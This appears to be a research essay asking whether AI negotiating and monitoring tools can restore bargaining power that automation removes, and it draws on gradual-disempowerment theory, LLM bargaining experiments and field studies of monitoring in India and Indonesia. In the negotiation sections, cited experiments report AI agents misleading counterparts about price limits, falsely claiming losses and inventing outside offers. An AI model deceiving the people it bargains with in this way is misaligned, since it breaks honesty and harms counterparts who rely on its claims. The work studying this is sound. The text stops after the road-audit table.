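# Capability versus leverage: can AI tools restore bargaining power that automation removes?

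## What capability and leverage are, and how automation could separate them

Capability and leverage are different sources of influence in a negotiation or political dispute. Capability is the capacity to analyze, monitor, argue or negotiate well. Leverage is the power to make another party worse off if it refuses, by withholding something it needs or imposing a loss on it. A factory union has capability if it knows the labor code and can prove from the company's accounts that the company could afford a 5 percent raise. A union that cannot prove this still has leverage if its members can stop the plant by walking out. Unions that win usually have some of both, so it is easy to credit a good argument for a raise that the threat of a strike obtained.

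AI tools can affect both capability and leverage. A language model can help any union office read a contract, check a payroll against it and draft a grievance at little cost. Similar systems may also come to do the work that made the union's members hard to replace. If both happen, the union will be able to argue its case better but have less power to win concessions. The question is whether, if leverage is lost, the gain in capability could make up for it, for unions and also for citizens and regulators. That loss is not certain, since employers and governments still depend on people for a great deal, and some evidence weighs against the more pessimistic forecasts.

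### What people can withhold

Firms and governments need four main things from ordinary people: labor, taxes, votes and cooperation. Withdrawal means withholding any of these, or threatening to. Cooperation, the most loosely defined of the four, includes soldiers following orders, clerks processing forms, and the large majority of people obeying the rules when no officer is watching. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even basic state functions such as collecting taxes depend more on widespread voluntary compliance than on constant coercion.

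Leverage can also work without withdrawal. A regulator who can fine a company has leverage over it even if the company needs nothing from the regulator. Such a penalty is a sanction if someone is able and willing to impose it when a failure comes to light. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes the same distinction between what the other side depends on and what losses it can suffer, in a model where the other side is AI itself.

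The economist Albert Hirschman drew a related distinction in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Hirschman thought that voice generally worked better with a believable threat of exit behind it. He also saw that very easy exit can deprive an organization of voice, because the most demanding members leave first.

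AI tools mostly add to voice by making complaints better documented, better written and more numerous. Automation changes the value of exit. Anyone can quit a job, but quitting gives a worker leverage only if the employer would rather they stayed. A strike falls between exit and voice because workers leave temporarily to win a hearing, and it depends just as much on the employer needing them.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

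Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. It doesn't require an AI to seize power, as in the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument in six claims, and the part about leverage is roughly as follows.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, and nothing in their nature guarantees it.
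2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labor and thought.
3. AI systems become competitive substitutes for people in almost all of these roles, and firms and states adopt them because their rivals will.
4. Institutions then need people less. Deliberate steering loses force as well, since a strike or a boycott works through the same need.
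5. The incentive to respond to people weakens, and institutions drift toward whatever else rewards them.

The argument assumes that much of the reason institutions have served people is that they needed them. As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite the share of US output that goes to pay for labor, which has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending, at around 70 percent. On states, they follow the historian Charles Tilly, who held that rulers became more responsive because they relied on their subjects for money and soldiers. They use states that live on oil revenue as an example of what happens when rulers rely less on their subjects. They concede that the contribution of need is hard to judge, because nobody has yet seen a society without it. If law, habit or conviction mattered more than need, the later steps of the argument are much weaker.

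The claim about substitutes is a strong premise about technology. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sum to do and why. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI may do both. Their argument does not require this to happen everywhere at once, but it does require the remaining human tasks to be too few or too minor for people to stop anything important by refusing to do them.

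The next step in the argument is that institutions that need people less will respond to them less. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways this could happen in states. If tax revenue comes from AI profits instead of wages, a government has less reason to look after its citizens' productivity. Automating the police and army removes officers who might refuse an order, along with the need to keep the population they come from reasonably content. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret leave less room for human discretion, and may become too complicated for citizens to use without help. The conclusion does not follow by logic alone, because a government could go on responding to people it does not need, out of legal duty or for fear of losing an election. Evidence from actual disputes can help test this step, though not yet the forecast about technology.

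The scenario also assumes that nobody stops the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that its feedback loops all reinforce the danger and that society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, even though the history of technology is full of mobilization and conflict. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the question and answered that economic pressures spread to politics and culture, because companies that profit from replacing people use the profits to influence the politics and culture that might have restrained them. Jedlička's objection is most persuasive about timing. He expects that the anticipation of advanced AI could itself set off upheaval, in which case people would be acting while employers and governments still need them. Once they are no longer needed, mobilization runs into the original problem that a crowd has leverage only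 if it can impose a loss on somebody.

Redistribution does not obviously solve the problem either. A state that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income may keep people comfortable, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it also gains economic leverage over its citizens, who used to have some leverage over the state.

### A worked bargain

The weakening is easiest to see in a small example. A worker and a firm can together produce something worth 100. Without an agreement the worker can get 20 elsewhere, and the firm can get 30 by other means. Each of these amounts is an outside option: what a party gets if the two reach no agreement. (Economists also call it the disagreement point, and negotiation manuals the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) Neither side will take less than its outside option, which accounts for 50 of the 100. The other 50 is the surplus, or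 the gains from agreement. Bargaining weight is the share of the surplus that a party captures, so

worker's pay = worker's outside option + bargaining weight × surplus.

An even split gives the worker 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 45. If the worker is a far better negotiator and has a weight of 0.9, the worker gets 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65, which is 20 more.

Now suppose automation raises the firm's outside option to 78 because a machine can do nearly the whole job. The two outside options add up to 98, and the surplus shrinks to 2. An even split gives the worker 21 and a weight of 0.9 gives 21.8, so the skill that used to add 20 to the worker's share now adds 0.8. Skill here affects only how the gains from agreement are divided, so its value shrinks as they do. The table adds two variations.

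| Situation | Value of agreement | Worker's outside option | Firm's outside option | Surplus | Worker's pay, even split | Worker's pay, weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 65 |
| A machine can replace the worker | 100 | 20 | 78 | 2 | 21 | 21.8 |
| The machine also makes the worker more productive | 150 | 20 | 78 | 52 | 46 | 66.8 |
| A machine can replace the worker, but refusing a deal costs the firm 40 | 100 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 41 | 57.8 |

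The row with the more productive worker shows that the result depends heavily on the premise about substitutes. A firm with an excellent machine will still pay well for a person if the two together produce much more than the machine alone. In the row with the penalty, a loss of 40 restores most of what the worker had before, even though the penalty doesn't increase the firm's need for the worker.

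Real negotiations often cover several issues, and a good negotiator can find trades that increase the total value of the agreement. This would help even a replaceable worker. If better advice raised the total from 100 to 105, the worker's share under an even split after automation would rise from 21 to 23.5. That is a larger gain than the jump in bargaining weight produced, but the share would still be far below 45.

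*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) traces much of bargaining power to patience. In its example, a seller would accept £50,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they probably settle at £60,000; if the buyer is desperate and the seller is in no hurry, the price rises to about £69,000. Information matters too. A union's demands depend on whether it knows the firm's revenue, and Muthoo describes strikes as a costly way for one side to convince the other of facts that only the first side knows. An AI adviser can plausibly help by keeping a nervous client from conceding early, or by estimating the revenue well enough to make a strike unnecessary, but it cannot pay the client's rent while they hold out for a better deal.

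Patience and leverage overlap, as one of Muthoo's cases shows. Before Margaret Thatcher's government confronted the British miners' union, it had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal. The miners could still shut the pits, but the stockpile would maintain the coal supply for many months, so the government did not need to out-argue them. Similarly, a strike fund helps a union hold out longer against an employer.

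Economists use several bargaining formulas, and the numbers in the example depend on which one is chosen. Under the outside option principle, an outside option matters only if it beats what a party would get from the ordinary split. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, examine the principle for a seller who faces two buyers, and find that it describes one natural equilibrium while others allow a range of higher prices. In the example, the principle gives the worker 50 before automation, because neither outside option, 20 or 30, beats half of 100. It gives the worker 22 afterwards, because the firm's new option of 78 does. A more skilled bargainer, with a weight of 0.9, would get 70 before automation but still only 22 afterwards, so the extra skill no longer makes a difference. Whatever the formula, a firm that can get 78 elsewhere will never leave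 the worker more than 22, however well the worker bargains.

A more awkward problem is that weight and outside option may not be separate. In a theory by József Sákovics and a coauthor, the agreement reflects how an open conflict between the parties would turn out, and their relative power shapes each partial settlement along the way. If this theory is closer to the truth, some apparent negotiating skill is actually leverage, and better arguments would shift a deal less than they do in the example.

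Evidence on older machines suggests that the firm's outside option matters in practice. Leduc and Liu (2024) use a model of the business cycle to argue that the threat of automation alone weakens workers in wage negotiations and holds back wage growth when the economy picks up. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) studied German manufacturing between 1997 and 2018, measuring employer power as the gap between what an additional worker brings in and what the worker is paid. On average, workers received 79 cents of each euro that an additional worker brought in. To separate the effect of the technology from local conditions, Byambasuren predicted each German region's exposure from the spread of industrial robots in other rich European countries.

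Greater exposure to robots raised employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. Byambasuren gives the same explanation as the worked example, that robots improve what the firm can get without a deal, even before it has installed any. The effect appeared where unions were weak, which suggests that organizing can weaken the threat. This evidence is only suggestive, since those regions differ in other ways too, and an industrial robot replaces far fewer tasks than the premise about AI requires.

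### Where the argument might fail

One reply is that many groups have latent leverage, meaning leverage they would have if their members acted together but have never used because they cannot coordinate. Tools that help people find each other, agree on a demand and trust that others will turn up could help them use it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list tools for collective cooperation and bargaining among their possible remedies, along with AI delegates that would advocate for people.

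In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) expect people who become economically useless to lose their bargaining power over social and political matters too, and they ask why there has been so little resistance. They model two movements that fight a series of battles. Each movement has a fixed total strength, which it can keep whole or split into parts, and the odds in a battle depend on the relative size of the parts that meet. By their formula, a united movement wins half the time against a united opponent of equal total strength, while a movement split into five parts wins about 20 percent of the time.

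Uniting requires each member to give something up at the start for a benefit that comes later, if at all, so members who expect to lose or who care little about the future hold back. A coordination tool could make joining easier or success seem more likely, but it does not add to the movement's total strength. If the opponent becomes four times as strong, even a fully united movement wins only 20 percent of the time, the same rate as a divided movement when the two sides were equally strong. The model is more an illustration than a measurement, but it separates the gain from uniting, which tools could deliver, from the loss of relative strength, which they could not reverse.

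Rights might also substitute for the power to withdraw. Muthoo observes that people who have been unemployed for a long time will take work at almost any wage, and suggests that an important role of minimum wage law is to strengthen their bargaining position. Such a law applies even if the employer could manage without them. An enforceable contract can have the same effect as the penalty of 40 in the table, and capability may matter a great deal here because someone has to notice the breach and prove it. But a right protects no one if the court or ministry responsible for enforcing it has no reason of its own to act. Someone would then need enough leverage over the enforcer to penalize it for refusing.

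The last reply is that people would still have their votes, which do not depend on work. A retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and a government that loses an election loses office whether or not it needed the voters' labor. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this is enough. The vote is formal power, which the law grants, while actual power rests on force, wealth or organization. They think a state that depends less on its citizens would lose less by taking back their liberties. In the milder version of their scenario, people still vote, but the politicians they elect turn to AI systems to learn what to legislate, how to draft it and what the law already is.

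## AI agents that negotiate: how much does skill change the deal?

The example of the worker and the firm used arbitrary bargaining weights to represent skill. Experiments with AI agents can measure the effect of skill, because a researcher can swap a strong language model for a weak one while keeping the goods and the people behind the agents the same. Very few of these experiments also change what a party gets if the talks fail, so they offer much better evidence on skill than on lost leverage.

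### A market run by Claude agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents spent a week in December 2025 buying and selling the belongings of 69 of the AI company's employees. The company's model Claude first interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods.

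Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The same people offered the same items in every copy, so Anthropic could compare an item's price when different models handled the sale. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus negotiated for the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

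On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 12 or 13 percent of the mean price, $20.05. They are more than a fifth of the median price, $12, because a few expensive items raised the mean. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the trades, so some of the price difference may come from finding better partners rather than from haggling. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) cites a second Anthropic pilot, Project Swap, as also reporting that model quality affects prices.

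Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who did so paid no less than other buyers.

The participants did not notice the gap between the models. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could be due to chance. People with a worse agent may therefore not realize that they would benefit from a better one.

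Project Deal is good evidence that skill moves prices between parties who can both walk away. If a negotiation failed, the seller kept the item, and the buyer kept the money and could choose from more than 500 other listings. The stakes were low, with goods such as a set of 19 ping-pong balls, and nobody needed a sale to pay rent. Nothing in this market resembled the position of a worker whom a machine can replace, bargaining with an employer who hardly needs the deal.

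### What the stronger models do differently

Price gaps of this kind had already appeared in simulations with older models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and real estate, with only the seller knowing the wholesale cost. They first had DeepSeek-R1 bargain against itself as a baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model. Weaker sellers took in 9.5 percent less on average for the same goods, while weaker buyers paid between 1 and 2 percent more. The seller's model generally mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer was GPT-3.5, compared with 2.6 points for changing the buyer when the seller was GPT-3.5.

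Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with generous budgets bargained less and tended to accept any price below their limit, even though they were told to get the lowest price possible. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. These are basic mistakes that better models mostly avoid.

Among competent models, much of the difference lies in the opening offer and how fast an agent concedes. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measured the fraction of the remaining gains that an agent conceded in each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded 0.67 per round as a buyer and got 24.3 percent of the gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded 0.43 per round as a seller and kept 72.6 percent, but it closed the fewest deals of any seller, at 91.7 percent. A seller with other buyers waiting can reasonably risk losing one sale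 in twelve to get better terms. The same risk may be terrible for someone with a single employer and no savings, so even this kind of skill is easier to use from a position of leverage.

Negotiating skill is also becoming easier to supply. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on exercises from business school negotiation courses and found that GPT-5 matched or beat trained students. The researchers then added software that made a model track the other side's preferences and plan each round. In a job negotiation over several issues, pairs of students realized 87 percent of the largest possible joint gain. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents realized 80 percent without the planning software and 90 percent with it, while GPT-5 rose only one percentage point from 96 percent.

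Both sides benefit from the extra joint gain. But if such aids become cheap for everyone, a union's agent and an employer's agent should become closer in skill, and how the two sides divide the gains should then depend more on their patience and outside options.

### Patience and the division of gains

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the most detailed test of what decides how the gains from a deal are divided. It covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller who can make a good for 30 a unit bargains with a buyer who can resell it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for at most ten rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree.

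Each agent in this game has a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies its profit once for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 is worth 90 in the second round and 81 in the third. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth 40 and then 16. Both agents' prompts included both discount factors.

A simpler game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982, shows why patience should matter so much. Two parties divide a known sum, and each makes an offer in turn. Suppose the first has discount factor *a* and gets a share *x* whenever it proposes, and the second has factor *b* and gets *y* whenever it proposes. The first party need only offer the second as much as the second would get by refusing and proposing a round later, so 1 − *x* = *b* × *y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *a* × *x*. Together these give

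*x* = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a* × *b*).

A proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 who faces a party with a factor of 0.4 gets 0.6 / 0.64, or about 94 percent. If they swap factors, the proposer gets about 16 percent. The impatient side accepts a poor offer because waiting would destroy most of what it could win.

Liang and Xu compared their agents with a more elaborate benchmark that allows for the buyer's private knowledge, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side makes its best move given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly after each offer. Bargainers who followed it would settle after 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 rounds, but they agreed in 98.9 percent of cases and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gains before subtracting the cost of delay.

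In the main block of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The table shows how much of the variation in results came from each of the four factors Liang and Xu varied in that block.

| What varied | Variation in total value created | Variation in the buyer's share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Model tier (capability) | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Stated patience | 0.5% | 13.8% |
| High or low demand | 1.9% | 0.3% |
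| Who made the first offer | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four together | 7.1% | 15.4% |

The four factors together explain 15.4 percent of the variation in how the gains were divided, and patience accounts for 13.8 of those 15.4 points, or about 90 percent. Some of the remaining variation reflects which company made the model, which was not one of the four factors. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The effect of patience also depends on the values Liang and Xu chose for it. A patience value of 0.4 describes a party in desperate need of a quick deal, and a narrower range would have explained less of the variation.

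Capability also had little chance to affect the division here, because each model negotiated with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu therefore ran a separate test with unequal models. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35 percent of the gains. When GPT-5.2 was the buyer, it got 52 percent. Switching the roles thus raised the buyer's share by about 17 percentage points, partly because GPT-5.2 held out longer as a seller. In the same pairings, making the seller the impatient side instead of the buyer raised the buyer's share from about 26 to 67 percent. Skill therefore affected the division, but less than half as much as patience did over this range.

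Across companies, a model's general ability was a poor guide to its share of the gains from a deal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67 percent of the gains as a buyer against other companies' top models, while Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, got only 27 percent as a seller.

Capability mattered more for the total value of the agreement. The top models captured 98.9 percent of the possible gains, and the weakest tier captured 91.0 percent. In 19.2 percent of negotiations, the weakest tier also accepted a contract that would lose money for one side, despite an explicit instruction to reject such contracts. The middle tier did so in 0.6 percent, and the top tier never did. Most of these losses came from buyers who overestimated their revenue.

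Avoiding such a contract is probably the most dependable benefit a capable agent can offer a weak party. It keeps the client from ending up with less than their outside option, even when the other side has little need for them. But it cannot improve that outside option, and a simple automatic check of the profit would catch many of the same errors.

The models also split the gains more evenly than the theory predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, buyers in the experiment got 40 percent of the gains, compared with about 13 percent in the theoretical benchmark. With the factors reversed, buyers got 71 percent, compared with 91 percent in the benchmark. An impatient party might find this reassuring, but a company that trains its own agent for profit has good reason to train this tendency out.

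### Can an agent bluff about patience?

In these experiments, an agent's patience was a number in its prompt, so a client could tell its agent to act more patient than the client was. Liang and Xu tested this by changing an agent's stated patience and calculating its payoff from the client's true patience, while keeping the other agent's patience factor at 0.9. For sellers whose true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best with 0.9 in the prompt. For buyers with the same true factor, three models did best by overstating their patience, two by understating it and four by stating it accurately. When the buyer's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more by understating it.

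Pretending to be patient can get a better deal, at least for sellers. But the prompt for the buyer's agent presented the seller's inflated patience as a fact. The design does not separate the effect of the seller's agent holding out, as instructed, from the effect of the buyer's agent expecting it to. Liang and Xu acknowledge that they did not test what happens when patience is private.

A counterpart who doubts an agent's claim that its client can hold out could check records, such as a union's published accounts or the date on a lease, or could wait. Agents exchange offers in seconds, so ten refusals in a morning don't show whether the client can go three weeks without wages. An employer who suspects a bluff can stop replying for three weeks, and the claim then fails unless the client can hold out that long. If every client can use the same prompt to make an agent claim patience, the claim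 should persuade nobody.

This reasoning suggests that a bluff is safest in small, hurried deals where checking it would cost the counterpart more than it could save, or where the counterpart's deadline comes first. A bluff looks much weaker in a wage dispute, where both sides have weeks to investigate and an employer that can automate the work may be happy to wait. These are inferences from bargaining theory, and they could be proved wrong by an experiment with a suspicious counterpart in which how long each side can wait is private.

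*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides better evidence on lies about price limits. In its experiments, pairs of agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained over groceries. When both agents knew both limits, they settled close to the midpoint. When only one agent knew the other's limit, the informed agent tended to mislead its counterpart about its own limit, but still got only 28 to 42 percent of the gains. Informed agents drifted toward the ambitious offers of their less informed counterparts.

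In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied agents negotiating over a car. Sellers that received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities identified them correctly and early, but often accommodated them without asking for enough in return, so buyers did better and sellers did worse. The final agreement followed the first price offered much more closely than what either side valued.

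An agent that has the facts to check a claim may not use them, and having too few facts makes things worse. In one negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller's agent falsely claimed that the price would mean a loss, and the buyer's agent, which had very little information, later repeated the false cost in its own explanation. A single conversation cannot show how common this is. Opportunities to bluff may also disappear, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training agents for profit made them stronger but less honest bargainers.

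An agent can also reveal its client's weakness. Liu tested agents against a scripted counterpart that exploits everything it learns. If an agent states the lowest amount its client will accept, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and never raises its offer. A simple rule-based agent that had been winning 70 percent of the available gain won none of it once Liu added one sentence revealing the limit. Seventeen openly available language models revealed their client's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. The script is harsher than current AI counterparts, which often fail to exploit such a slip, but a large company could write a similar script without AI. For a client with a weak outside option, an agent's ability to keep that weakness private matters more than its ability to bluff.

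### Changing what happens if talks fail

Liang and Xu deliberately set both outside options to zero, so their agents got nothing if they failed to reach a deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) varied the outside options, using four small OpenAI models, the newest from spring 2025. The models negotiated over a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In six scenarios, the prompts made one or both parties strong or weak. A strong buyer was an investor with several similar houses to choose from, while a weak one had small children, an impatient wife and no other leads.

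The models mostly ignored the strength of their bargaining position. With background information about the house, GPT-4o-mini reached a median price of $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano stayed within about $1,000 of $235,000. Sellers in a weak position still opened high, and some models conceded more when their position was strong. In the balanced version of the game, o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7 percent of the time, more often than the human negotiators did.

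Leverage may still matter between AI agents. Shah and colleagues described the outside options in words but left the price limits unchanged, so nothing in the payoffs forced a weak seller to accept less. There is also no human benchmark for the unequal scenarios, because the human negotiators, who typically settled near $230,000, played only the balanced version. An agent that overlooks its client's strong position wastes leverage the client really has, though newer models may no longer make this mistake.

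No published experiment up to November 2026 appears to vary both outside options and model strength. Such a test would be fairly easy to build. It could give the employer a fallback of 30 in half the negotiations and 78 in the other half, and randomly assign the worker a strong or a weak model. The worked example implies that the stronger model would add a lot to the worker's pay when the fallback is 30 and almost nothing when it is 78. A sizable gain at 78 would be evidence against the pessimistic view.

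In Liu's disputes over refunds and bills, a company's agent raised its offer when the customer's agent produced a valid receipt, and could raise it again after a formal complaint. The rule-based agent that used both reached the right outcome without breaching its duties in 92 percent of cases. Two agents that made steady concessions and never used either did so in 13 and 15 percent of cases. Capability made a large difference here, but only because Liu's script obliges the company to respond to receipts and complaints. The same diligence would have been nearly useless if the company could ignore them.

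In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) kept skill constant and changed leverage through the voting rule. Three copies of one model each represented a group, one of them proposed a plan, and all three voted. If the vote failed, each group received a fallback payoff. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule, and all 15 left some group worse off than its fallback. When each group had a veto, 2 of 24 passed, and both benefited every group.

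The veto protected the weakest group but usually left it with no deal. In one game, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if no deal passed. The second group's agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered 77, 33 and 71 instead, the second agent voted no, and every group got its no-deal score. In a series of 60 games with a veto, the threatened group's agent always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but only 6 games ended in such a deal.

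Ali then showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, and the number of deals that benefited everyone rose to 31 out of 60. That is a large improvement from a simple aid, although a proposer picking plans at random would have offered such a deal about as often. The aid worked in games where the proposer needed the threatened group's vote. Under majority rule the proposer can do without that vote, and Ali did not put offers made with the aid to a majority vote.

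## Monitoring nurses, teachers, roads and factories: what happens when no penalty follows

Health departments and factory owners can ignore evidence, whereas the company in Liu's simulated disputes was scripted to respond to it. Economists have run large field experiments that gave better evidence of a failure to people who might or might not act on it. None of these experiments used AI; the evidence came from time stamps, cameras, engineers, report cards and extra inspections. An AI monitor would mostly provide the same record of who is failing and how badly, at lower cost, so the results are a reasonable guide to what such a record can achieve.

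### Nurses in Udaipur

In Udaipur District in Rajasthan, India, the government runs village health posts called subcenters, each with at least one nurse. During a 2003 survey with weekly visits, the subcenters were closed 56 percent of the time, usually because the nurse had not come. Seva Mandir, a local nongovernmental organization (NGO), then agreed with the government to record the nurses' attendance. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) evaluated the scheme in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*.

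Seva Mandir monitored the nurse at 33 randomly chosen one-nurse subcenters every Monday, when the district had ordered all nurses to be at their posts. Another 39 one-nurse subcenters served as a comparison. At 16 two-nurse subcenters, it monitored the "additional" nurse, who had a yearly contract, three days a week, with 12 more subcenters for comparison. Monitored nurses had to stamp a register on the wall three times a day with a tamper-resistant machine that printed the date and time.

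Seva Mandir turned the registers into monthly absence reports, but the government's health administration paid the nurses and controlled the penalties. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month was to lose pay for each recorded absence. If she missed more than half again in a second month, she was to be suspended.

The researchers measured attendance through unannounced visits. Between May and October 2006, they found the nurse present on 59 percent of monitored days in the one-nurse subcenters, compared with 30 percent in the comparison group. From November 2006 to June 2007, attendance was 43 percent in both groups. By July 2007 the monitored nurses were, if anything, less likely to be at work on a Monday than the others. The additional nurses' improvement lasted longer but had also disappeared by the end.

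The registers help explain the decline. As attendance fell, they showed more days with a "machine problem" and more "exempt days", when a nurse had an official reason to be elsewhere, but no rise in recorded absences. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until she got a working one, and some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Exempt days required the cooperation of her supervisors, who were supposed to verify them. The increase in exempt days came from reported field work, such as surveys and immunization, which was much harder to check than official meetings, which had not become more frequent. Very few nurses lost pay in the later months.

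Seva Mandir had sent the district's chief medical officer graphs showing the rise in exempt days, so the health administration probably knew about it. Banerjee and colleagues think health officials could not openly cancel the scheme because the head of the district wanted it, but the nurses were pressing them to get rid of it. Excusing absences let them satisfy both. Patients had little influence. Local governments had hardly any power over the health administration, and the state legislator represented many villages with other priorities. Most patients had already moved to private providers and traditional healers, and they didn't come back even while the nurses' attendance was up.

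Better monitoring could have closed some of the loopholes. Location data from a phone might have shown whether a nurse who reported immunization work had left home. Banerjee and colleagues note that the exemptions complied with the rules on paper, so the district head had no grounds to discipline anyone. Proof that the exemptions were false might have provided those grounds. But the officials who granted the exemptions already knew enough to stop, so the proof would have had to reach the district head, who would have had to consider it worth a fight with the health administration.

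### Teachers in the same district

Seva Mandir had tried monitoring earlier in its own informal schools, where it employed the teachers. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) studied a scheme that used cameras to record attendance every day and tied each teacher's salary to it. *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*, by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that the experiment covered 113 schools from 2003 to 2006 and that students received about 30 percent more days of instruction.

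*Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna, 2005), an early account of the results, reports teacher absence of 22 percent in the schools with cameras and 42 percent in the comparison schools. Test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The improvement also lasted. Banerjee and colleagues, who knew both schemes well, describe the teacher scheme as much more sustained than the nurse scheme.

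The cameras and the new pay rule were introduced together, so the experiment could not test either alone. To separate their effects, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan built a statistical model of how teachers decide whether to work on a given day. In a 2010 version of their paper, they concluded that the teachers' response to pay was enough to explain the whole difference between the two groups of schools. If that is right, being watched had little effect by itself. The cameras were still essential, because an employer cannot pay by attendance without knowing who attended.

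The contrast with the nurses suggests that it matters who controls the penalty, but the two settings differed in other ways:

- **The work.** A teacher was supposed to be in one place, so a photograph settled the question. A nurse often had a legitimate reason to be out.
- **The size of the penalty.** The nurses' rule tolerated absence on up to half of the monitored days, while the teachers' pay varied with attendance.
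- **Job security.** Informal schools hire on short contracts and have plenty of applicants, while the regular nurses had tenure. J-PAL, a research network that runs many such experiments, warns that government teachers often have more political power and that the camera scheme might be hard to impose on them.

Job security is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the additional nurses had only yearly contracts and their improvement disappeared too. But they reported to the same officials who excused everyone else. This is still a comparison of two cases, and nobody randomly assigned whether an NGO or a health department controlled pay.

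### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared government audits with monitoring by villagers in 608 Javanese villages, each about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had been paid. After building four short test roads to learn how much material disappears in honest construction, Olken compared each road's estimated cost with the village's accounts.

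Some villages learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 percent. Separately, some villages received 300 or 500 invitations to public meetings where the project team had to account for the money. Javanese villagers rarely attend such meetings uninvited, so a village head who controls the invitations can choose the audience. In a third of the villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form.

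| Measure | Spending missing without it | Spending missing with it | Change in missing materials | Change in missing wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced government audit | 27.7% | 19.2% | −7.8 points | −7.7 points |
| Invitations to meetings | 25.2% | 23.0% | +1.4 points | −18.7 points |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% | −2.8 points | −9.9 points |

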